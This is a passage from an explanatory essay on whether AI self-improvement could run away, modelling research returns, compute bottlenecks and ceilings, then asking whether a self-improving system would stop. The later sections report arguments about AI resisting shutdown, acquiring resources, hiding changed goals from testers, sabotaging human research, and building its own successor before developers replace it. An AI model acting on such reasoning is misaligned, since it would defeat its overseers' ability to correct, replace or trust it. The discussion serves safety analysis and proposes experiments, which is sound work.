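Growth therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if effort doubles every year, E^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ each year. For A to grow steadily, A^β has to rise by the same factor, so A rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

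Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses a β of 0.5 and a first doubling time of six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to improve a thousandfold | Time to improve a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 8.3 years | 32 years |

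At r = 1.2, all the doublings together take about seven and a half years, after which the equation makes A infinite. No real system would get that far, so the equation must fail before then. At r = 0.7, growth keeps slowing but never ends, and A eventually passes any level, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. So even when r is below 1, growth ends only if the software reaches a ceiling or research effort stops. With constant effort, A would still keep rising, roughly as the square of time when β is 0.5.

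The length of each doubling depends on β as well as r. Forethought assumes that λ is 1, in which case each doubling at r = 0.7 takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, the software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. So progress could be very fast for a while even with r below 1, particularly just after AI takes over the research.

### From better software to more research

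The step from A to E is easiest to justify when an improvement reduces the computing power needed to run a system, because the same hardware can then run proportionally more copies. When an improvement makes the system more capable, there is no obvious way to convert the gain into a number of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that effective research labour is proportional to A in this case too, but they call the assumption potentially questionable.

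An estimate of how fast these returns fall could be wrong in either direction. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. This suggests that making AI systems more capable matters more than running more copies of them. But a system can also get better at its tasks without getting better at research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that modify themselves and notes that a gain in one round doesn't guarantee a gain in the next. An agent may produce a series of better agents while its method of improving them stays the same.

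AI also does not do all the research yet. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the research and development work at the AI company Anthropic in March 2026 with no more than general direction from people, and 26% by August. People still had a larger part in the other 74%, so better software did not yet raise research effort proportionally.

### Harder ideas and faster researchers

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that growth of this kind is unlikely to run away, because good ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks hold back the rest of the process. There is a lot of evidence that good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

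However, r can be above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find, as happened with computer hardware. Hardware research needed more and more people, but its output grew much faster than its inputs. Forethought reports an estimate that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though it says this may be somewhat too high. The sceptic therefore has to show that the difficulty of improving AI software rises faster than the supply of automated researchers.

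Forethought collected estimates of r for several kinds of software. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, it compared a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems with workforce growth of about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4, though it advised particular caution about that figure. Its overall guess for AI software was between 1 and 4, because most of the estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training.

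AI researchers disagree about this as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the relevant evidence, but they also chose to work at firms that are trying to automate research.

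### Estimates from published papers

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for three fields of AI. It measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and progress by how fast the field's software became more efficient. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the estimate was 1.89, with a 90% chance of lying between 1.07 and 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The range for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, was 0.38 to 2.71.

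Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it doesn't account for errors in the choice of data. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. If those fields grew more slowly than language research, the true r would be higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of progress, so they had to assume software improved at a constant pace.

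Chan and colleagues calculated what these estimates would imply if AI did all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months and nothing else held progress back, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, which growth models usually rule out. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold increase would take nearly two years.

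### Efficiency and capability

The equation treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI software can then improve in efficiency, producing more with the same computing power on tasks AI already does, or in capability, becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks.

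In this model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If efficiency alone improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever more quickly and then waits for people to do theirs. If capability alone improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The smaller of the two returns determines the long-run outcome.

Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of staff at leading AI companies. The efficiency growth rate is based mainly on the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Averaged with three other estimates, this implies that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

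The capability estimate starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. To work out how much more research AI could automate as the horizon grows, he needed to know how much work consists of long tasks. He used 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, of which only 15 took more than four hours. On this basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

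He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Progress ran away in the 49% of simulations where both returns were above 1. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is too noisy to give a precise probability. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. The outcome depended heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Progress ran away in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth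 with the fastest.

### Computers for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model. If hardware is fixed, more researchers must share the same computers.

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of r, about 0.96, from OpenAI's staff and computing budget since November 2022. They gave computing about two-thirds of the weight because it takes about two-thirds of research spending. Under the same assumption, doubling research labour without adding computers raises total research input by only 26%, so r for a system with fixed hardware is a third of the original estimate. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the central estimates are then below 1. The upper end of the range for language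 models falls to 1.07.

A stricter assumption limits how much extra labour can speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula in which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. This limits the pace of research but doesn't limit how good the software can become. In the growth equation, a fixed maximum for E means that progress eventually slows but continues as long as the research does.

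The evidence conflicts on which assumption is right. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which means that extra labour can largely make up for a lack of computing power. When they counted only experiments close in size to the largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour can't replace computing power at all.

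The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Sometimes they can. OpenAI predicted certain properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, according to Forethought. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. But this doesn't help if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because those models grow by the same factor as efficiency does.

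Past progress may also have relied on growing computing power in a less obvious way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. Of the roughly 6,900-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computing. If only that 2.6-fold gain were available on fixed hardware, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, because researchers could still find new methods that work well at today's scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that tuning software for particular hardware and model sizes also always has a limit, and seems endless only because the hardware and models keep changing.

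To account for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. The size of that reduction depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, so these ranges can't show whether r would be above 1.

### The time each round takes

The growth equation also assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it largely determines how explosive growth can be.

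If every round takes at least a day, a year contains at most 365 rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so quality is finite at the end of the year, however large the gains are. For quality to pass every level before a fixed date, Ord proves that two conditions must hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added together, have no limit.

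The two sequences from the beginning show the difference. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. Even enormous gains in each round would not take quality past every level by then. If the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many finish within a year. Quality would then pass every level by the end of that year, even if the gains shrank as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

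Forethought suggests that training runs could keep getting shorter. If software became 30 times more efficient to train, a company could cut the training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some self-improvement loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the instructions that organise its work, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

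If rounds of improvement reach a minimum length and each still improves the software by the same percentage, growth becomes steadily exponential. Ord expects the growth rate to rise while AI takes over the research and rounds get shorter, then level off, and finally fall as the software approaches a ceiling. Progress could still be dangerously fast in the level phase. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, even though growth would still be exponential.

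### Kinds of ceiling

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop a self-improving system:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world. It couldn't predict every chaotic system, and it could lose a game that favoured its opponent.
- **Resources.** Even the best software and hardware can do only so much with the energy and matter available, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.
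- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
- **Training data.** Some skills depend on knowledge that people rarely write down, so a system may be unable to learn them from the data it has.
- **The starting system.** Its own limitations may leave it stuck before it reaches any of the others.

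A system that has reached the best possible neural network may still do better with another type of algorithm, if it can find one. Better data or new hardware could also raise some of the other limits. The system would have nothing better to find, whatever its resources, only if it reached the limits of intelligence itself.

Nobody knows how high these ceilings are. Forethought sees no good reason to expect one just above human ability. It notes that the first systems able to automate AI research will probably use far more computation in training than a person's brain uses while growing up, so there should be room to make training more efficient. The value of r must fall below 1 before a ceiling and reach zero at the ceiling, but this could happen after a few doublings or many.

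### What measurements can't show

Ord explains that measuring r over the next few years wouldn't show whether growth will run away, meaning that quality passes every level by a fixed date. That depends on the whole future course of improvement, and any stretch of measurements covers only part of it. For example, r could be 1.2 over the first 20 doublings and 0.7 from then on. Returns could also be low now and high later, perhaps after the discovery of a new type of algorithm.

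The quality of AI software could grow at a rising rate and still be finite at every date. This would happen if quality grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, even though that growth would eventually be faster than any exponential.

A ceiling can be just as hard to see in advance. A common equation for growth that levels off multiplies the normal growth rate by 1 − A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. A system at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its normal rate, and few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to detect the difference.

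When r is close to 1, it is hard to measure even whether successive doublings get shorter or longer. In Tadepalli's simulations, the smaller of the two returns had a median of 0.99, while his central estimate was 1.07. With a β of 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, an r of 1.07 would make the second doubling about four days shorter than the first, and an r of 0.99 would make it less than a day longer. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in one of the estimates Tadepalli uses, in which the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

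How fast returns appear to fall also depends on how progress is measured. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord also warns that a time horizon like METR's could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on one narrow range of tasks, even if it still lacked other abilities. Tadepalli's capability returns depend on that horizon, so they may overstate how much of AI research is becoming automated.

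Measurements of r are still useful evidence about the near future. If r were well above 1 and rounds kept getting shorter, that would be a good reason to expect progress to accelerate for some time.

### Data that would narrow the estimates

The most useful single number to know would be how fast AI software is becoming more efficient to run. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his simulations produced runaway progress, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The most relevant one covers only a few models whose weights anyone can download, and it infers computing costs from their prices. AI companies could measure this directly on their own systems.

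Companies also know how much they spend on researchers, on computers for experiments and on computers that run automated researchers. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report this breakdown, which would allow much better estimates of r. Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times. If generation times stopped falling while systems kept improving, that would be evidence that rounds were approaching a minimum length.

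Researchers can't use existing records to separate the effect of better ideas from that of more computers, because both grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Another is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would be expensive because a full test needs a training run as large as those of the leading companies.

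## Whether a self-improving system would choose to stop

A system that could keep improving its software would still have to decide whether to do so, because time and computing power used for self-improvement can't be used for other work. Writers on this question often discuss what such a system would "want", meaning only that it would act as if it were pursuing a goal, whether or not it has any feelings about that goal.

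### The case for continuing

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) makes the best-known case that a capable system would keep improving itself. He argues that goal-seeking systems will have a drive to do this, and defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better from then on, whatever its goal is. He doubts that restrictions would prevent self-improvement, because a system that can't change its own code might build a second program to do the computing it can't do itself.

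Omohundro adds two qualifications. A system would think carefully before changing itself, because a mistake that subtly altered its goals could make it work against its current goals for the rest of its existence. It would also remove flaws in its reasoning only if doing so did not take too many resources.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument but gave more weight to the resources that intelligence uses. Better reasoning helps with most goals, but an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes time, effort or storage, the agent may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He expects improvement to be worth most to an agent whose goals have almost no upper limit and that could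 become the first system far more intelligent than people.

### The case for doing something else

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, argues that each gain in intelligence may make the next one harder to find. If the next gain takes more resources than it is worth, a rational agent would use the intelligence it already has, or put the resources into something more useful, such as better sensors. The essay gives no measurements showing that this point is near, and some of its evidence is out of date. For example, it cites the lack of a program that had taught itself chess from the rules alone, but a later comment points out that one now has.

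Another comment on the essay suggests that gains might shrink quickly because some of the tasks involved are NP-hard, such as managing memory and laying out circuit boards, which involves a version of the travelling salesman problem. But a system can improve without perfect solutions. Helsgaun's program came within 0.09% of the shortest Korean tour in an hour, and a circuit with wires 0.09% longer than necessary would work almost as well as the best one. The objection is stronger for problems that are hard even to approximate.

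A system might also be bad at improving itself. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines whether a machine could improve without limit, which is a separate question from whether it would choose to. Early learning programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko started well and then stalled. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee. However, Hall sees no upper limit on what the scientific community as a whole can learn, and he finds this the most convincing argument.

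Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible but would need a community of systems, each as able as a research scientist. He asks whether a sped-up AI of average human intelligence would just get a lot of work done, while a more intelligent one would improve itself at an exponential rate. If so, a system without that higher intelligence should spend its time on work other than self-improvement, even if large improvements are possible in principle.

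A system that stopped working on itself could still improve through trade. According to prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, Hall argued elsewhere that the first human-level systems would be few and would trade with people for goods they couldn't make. A system could buy improvements in the same way. Suppose it is excellent at designing medicines and mediocre at AI research. If an hour of designing medicines earns enough to pay for research that would take the system two hours, it will improve faster by designing medicines and buying the research than by doing the research itself.

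### A model of the choice

A simple model can illustrate how these considerations combine. An agent has T periods in total. It spends the first s periods improving itself and produces nothing, then produces at a rate g(s) for the remaining T − s periods. Its total output is

(T − s) × g(s)

The agent does all its improving first because an improvement raises output in every later period. One more period of improvement raises the rate of production but leaves one period fewer in which to produce. The agent should stop improving when

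g′(s)/g(s) = 1/(T − s)

where g′(s) is the increase in g from a little more improvement, per period. With 50 periods left, for example, another period of improvement is worthwhile only if it makes the agent about 2% more productive.

The table gives the best stopping point for three possible versions of g. In each, the agent starts with a rate of 1.

| Rate of production after s periods of improvement | Best s if T = 100 | Best s if T = 10,000 |
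|---|---|---|
| √(1 + s), which has no ceiling | 33 | 3,333 |
| 1 + 9(1 − e^(−s/10)), which has a ceiling of 10 | 21 | 68 |
| 1.1ˢ, which grows by 10% each period | 90 | 9,990 |

In the first row, the best s is (T − 2)/3, so the agent spends about a third of its time on improvement however long it has. In the second row, an agent with 10,000 periods spends less than 1% of them on improvement, because by period 68 it has reached 99.9% of the ceiling. In the third row, improvements don't get harder to find, and the agent keeps improving until about ten periods are left.

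So with diminishing returns the agent has a best time to stop improving, but that time depends on how long it expects to operate. If it has no fixed end date but faces a 1% chance of permanent shutdown each period, the best s is about 49 in the first row and 23 in the second. If it could operate forever at no risk, it would have no best time to stop in any of the three cases, because the gains from each further delay would eventually exceed the losses, as they did for the trustees who could always do more good by waiting.

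Higher stakes don't necessarily justify more improvement. If output becomes ten times as valuable, the figures in the table stay the same, because the output the agent gives up while improving also becomes ten times as valuable. The stakes matter when improvement uses other resources too. Suppose each period of improvement in the first row, with 100 periods, uses energy worth 5 units of output. The best s falls from 33 to 18. If output then becomes ten times as valuable but the energy doesn't, the best s rises to 31.

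The agent loses little if it stops at slightly the wrong time. In the second row, with 10,000 periods, stopping at 100 instead of 68 reduces its output by only 0.2%. A mistake about the shape of the curve can be much worse. An agent that expects a ceiling of 10 and stops at 68 loses 79% of its possible output if its abilities would have followed the first row.

The agent could soon tell these two curves apart by watching its own progress, since its rate after ten periods would be 3.3 on the first and 6.7 on the second. A distant ceiling is much harder to detect. An agent that looks only one period ahead may also stop too early if the next large improvement takes several periods of work to find.

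### Stopping improvement and stopping work

An agent in this model stops improving itself so that it can pursue its goal full time, and from then on it is more productive than ever. Omohundro's main example is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off and takes over other computers, because both help it play more chess. It would have these reasons whether or not it was still improving itself. So evidence that a system will run out of worthwhile improvements is not evidence that it will stop acquiring resources.

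Conversely, a program that has to find one proof can finish while there are still many ways to make it faster. It then has no use for those speedups unless it expects more work.

A system might also stop because it has changed what counts as success. Omohundro imagines that the chess robot keeps a record of how many games it has won. The robot could increase the recorded number without playing, but this helps only if its goal is to maximise that number rather than to win actual games. In general, an agent that judges every change to itself by its present goal has no reason to adopt an easier goal. Even a robot that tampers with its record might keep optimising, because more memory would let it store a larger number.

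### Would a satisficer remain one?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximiser. A designer who chooses a satisficer so that the system will stop once it has done enough may therefore not get a system that stops.

Armstrong's satisficer meets its goal once its expected utility reaches a set level. For example, if it values each paper clip equally and has a target of 9, being 90% sure it has made ten paper clips is enough, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Armstrong points out that a maximiser would make at least as many paper clips in expectation as a satisficer, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, becoming a maximiser may be the easier way to reach its target.

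A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which the satisficer has no other way to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paper clips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paper clips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9.

- If she remains a satisficer, she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paper clips, which is below her target.
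- If she becomes a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

Sally therefore rewrites herself before the toss, but this result depends on her target. If it were 8.5 or less, she could meet it without changing, though nothing in her design would stop her from changing anyway. If it were above 9, neither option would meet it.

She could also avoid rewriting herself by committing in advance to refuse the first prize. Another commenter notes that a satisficer that chooses complete plans instead of single moves would already do this. Armstrong replies that such an agent would behave like a maximiser in many situations. If it could not work out every plan beforehand, it might become a maximiser as a precaution.

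The most important objection is that Armstrong should have made the target part of the satisficer's utility function. His version assigns the tenth paper clip as much value as the ninth, and the target is a separate rule that prevents the satisficer from acting on that preference. An agent able to remove the rule has a reason to do so. If paper clips beyond the ninth were worth nothing, Sally would expect a utility of 8.5 whether she took 9 or 10 after winning, so she would gain nothing by rewriting herself.

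This reply removes the motive in Sally's case. But as Armstrong says, an agent with such a utility function is already a maximiser; it just maximises something with an upper limit. The critic who raised the objection agreed, and their remaining disagreement was mainly about which agents to call satisficers.

The two designs can behave very differently. Suppose an agent can take a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paper clips. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would be content with the gamble, although it would almost certainly get nothing. An agent that doesn't value paper clips beyond the ninth would much rather make nine. But this second agent is not content with being 90% sure of making nine.

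### One more check

An agent with bounded utility, which can't rise above a fixed maximum, might keep working to make sure it has reached that maximum. Armstrong says it might obsessively count its paper clips. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, imagines an AI that has to clean the dust from one room without damaging the furniture. It might use a large share of the world's resources to recheck its work and rule out any error.

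Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The agent has made its nine paper clips, but there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted. Each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, because the agent corrects any mistake it finds. The first check adds 0.009 to the expected value, the second adds 0.0009, and so on. If each check also loses the agent a millionth of the value of success, it stops after four checks. If the loss is a millionth of that, it stops after ten. If checking loses it nothing, it never stops, because some risk always remains.

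Using time and resources gives an agent a reason to stop only if it lowers the agent's utility. A person who has counted nine paper clips has other things to do, but an agent that cares only about having nine paper clips has no other use for its time, electricity or computers, so checking again may not lower its utility at all. It would stop if the risks of another check outweighed the benefit, for example because the check could damage the paper clips or provoke people to switch the agent off. It would also stop recounting if every count relied on the same faulty camera, because another count would give it no new information, though it might then build a better camera.

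A designer can avoid this by giving the agent a goal of limiting the resources it uses. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists using as few resources as possible among the goals that would limit an AI's growth. Taken literally, this goal would stop the agent from making any paper clips, so the designer has to weigh resource use against the task. The agent may also shift its work onto resources the designer forgot to count.

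Another option is to tell the agent that being 99% sure is good enough, which makes it Armstrong's satisficer again. Once it reaches 99%, it has no reason to check further, but it could still reach that level by building a maximiser. Armstrong considered also requiring that the agent's confidence never fall below that level again, but concluded that the agent would then blind itself or turn itself off to avoid evidence that could lower its confidence.

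### Designs that hold back

Researchers have proposed other ways to build agents that stop optimising once a result is good enough. *Satisficer*, a LessWrong index page, lists work on the subject from 2011 to 2024, including a project on AI that "satisfies without overdoing it".

In 2017 Armstrong published counterexamples to the idea that nearly every agent capable of rewriting itself would become a maximiser. The counterexamples are agents that aim for an expected utility that is neither too low nor too high. Such an agent might want the expected number of paper clips to be as close as possible to 9. It has a reason not to become a paper clip maximiser, which would make far too many. It could still do harm, though, because it might use enormous resources to keep the expected number at exactly 9.

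Alex Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping many options open. For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of ten others. It picks at random from the outcomes that meet its aspiration level. If the values of the eleven outcomes are shuffled at random, the agent shuts down only one time in eleven on average. Lowering the aspiration level doesn't help, because shutdown is still no more likely to be acceptable than any other outcome. However, the calculation treats all arrangements of values as equally likely, whereas a designer can deliberately give shutdown a high value.

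A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard an agent optimises. It starts from the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, perhaps the top 1%. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as it would be for the person. If the person would build a dangerous maximiser once in a million choices, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. That limit is useful for a single decision, but a self-improving system might make 10,000 decisions in a short time.

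### A successor that the system can't trust

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a system might refuse to improve itself even when large gains are available, because an AI building a more capable successor faces the same danger as people building AI. The successor may have different goals and be powerful enough to pursue them at its creator's expense.

The obvious solution is for the system to copy its goal into its successor. Salib sees two problems with this. The first is that the goal may refer to the system itself. If each system is rewarded only for the paper clips it makes, the two will compete for metal.

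The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which training gives a system a different goal from the one its trainers reward. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests in a virtual world, where each chest took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

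A system trained to make paper clips might similarly come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first system would consider it a failure. To pass on its real goal, the first system would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which Salib expects to be about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

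Salib then asks in what order AI systems will acquire three abilities: recognising this risk, improving themselves, and making sure that successors share their goals. Of the six possible orders, he thinks this one is the most likely, because each ability seems to require most of the one before it. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of making sure that successors share their goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

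The earlier model gives some idea of how strong this reason would be. Suppose that each period of self-improvement carries a 1% chance of changing the agent's goals, and that its output is then worthless by its present goal. The agent now maximises

(T − s) × g(s) × 0.99ˢ

With 10,000 periods, the best s falls from 3,333 to 48 in the first row of the table and from 68 to 23 in the second. When returns are diminishing, even a small risk to the agent's goals can make it stop improving much earlier. In the third row, the best s falls only from 9,990 to 9,988, even though the agent's goals would then have less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of surviving. The agent would accept that gamble because its output would be enormous if they did survive, but an agent with bounded utility would refuse it.

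One objection to Salib's argument is that many improvements, such as faster processors or better tools, needn't involve a successor with new goals. Another is that a system could make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, but replies that a large increase in speed might still change a system's priorities. He adds that a system would need so many steps to build its own chips that people might notice and intervene.

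A cautious system could also test a successor in isolation and keep a backup of its old self. Testing would catch obvious failures, but a successor with different goals would have a reason to hide those goals until it could stop anyone from reversing the change.

A stronger objection is that refusing to improve may not protect the system's goals. Salib himself notes that people are likely to stop running old models when they develop better ones. Suppose a system thinks a successor it built would have a 60% chance of sharing its goals, while one its developers built would have a 10% chance. If it expects to be replaced soon anyway, it has a good reason to build the successor itself.

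Competition between AI systems could have a similar effect. Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate more easily than people do, for example by showing each other their code. He adds that they might sabotage human research by corrupting data or inserting bugs. This is speculation about future systems, and he acknowledges that working out another system's plans from its code may be very difficult.

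Omohundro and Salib agree that a capable system would be careful about changing itself. They disagree mainly about how long that care would delay the changes. Omohundro expects the system to study itself and then make them, while Salib thinks it could take a very long time to gain the necessary understanding.

### Who decides now

So far, developers decide when to improve AI systems and when to stop. Even at Anthropic, where AI does part of the research with little direction, the company chooses which systems to train and how much computing power to use. Progress since 2024 is therefore weak evidence against Salib's prediction, which is about what AI systems would do if they could choose.

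A company faces much the same choice as the agent in the model, because computers that run experiments can't serve customers at the same time. Its budget limits how long it can put off earning money. Competition can keep it improving its systems for longer than the improvements alone would justify. For example, an improvement that costs $1 million and is worth only $100,000 to customers may still be a good investment if it wins a $10 million market from a rival. Neither company can safely stop unless the other does too, even if both would be better off stopping.

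### Testing the choice

Researchers could test parts of this question by giving an existing AI agent a long series of similar tasks and a fixed amount of computing power to divide between doing the tasks and improving its own tools. Changing the number of tasks would show whether the agent spends more on its tools when it has more tasks to use them on, and whether it switches to only doing tasks before the series ends. Researchers could also change how much the tools can be improved, to see whether the agent detects the limit.

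A second experiment could penalise the agent for checking its work. If it kept checking after the penalty exceeded the expected gain, its designers would know it was not treating the penalty as a real loss. To test Salib's argument, researchers could offer the agent a more capable replacement and vary the evidence about whether the replacement shared its goals. They would also need a version of this experiment in which the agent expected its developers to replace it anyway.

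Such experiments would show only how particular agents behave, and agents trained by a different method could behave differently. An agent might also act differently if it recognised that it was being tested. To predict what a much more capable system would choose, researchers would need to know whether its goals had an upper limit and which costs it took into account. That requires a reliable way to read a system's goals from its parameters. Salib's cautious system would need the same ability before it could trust a successor.
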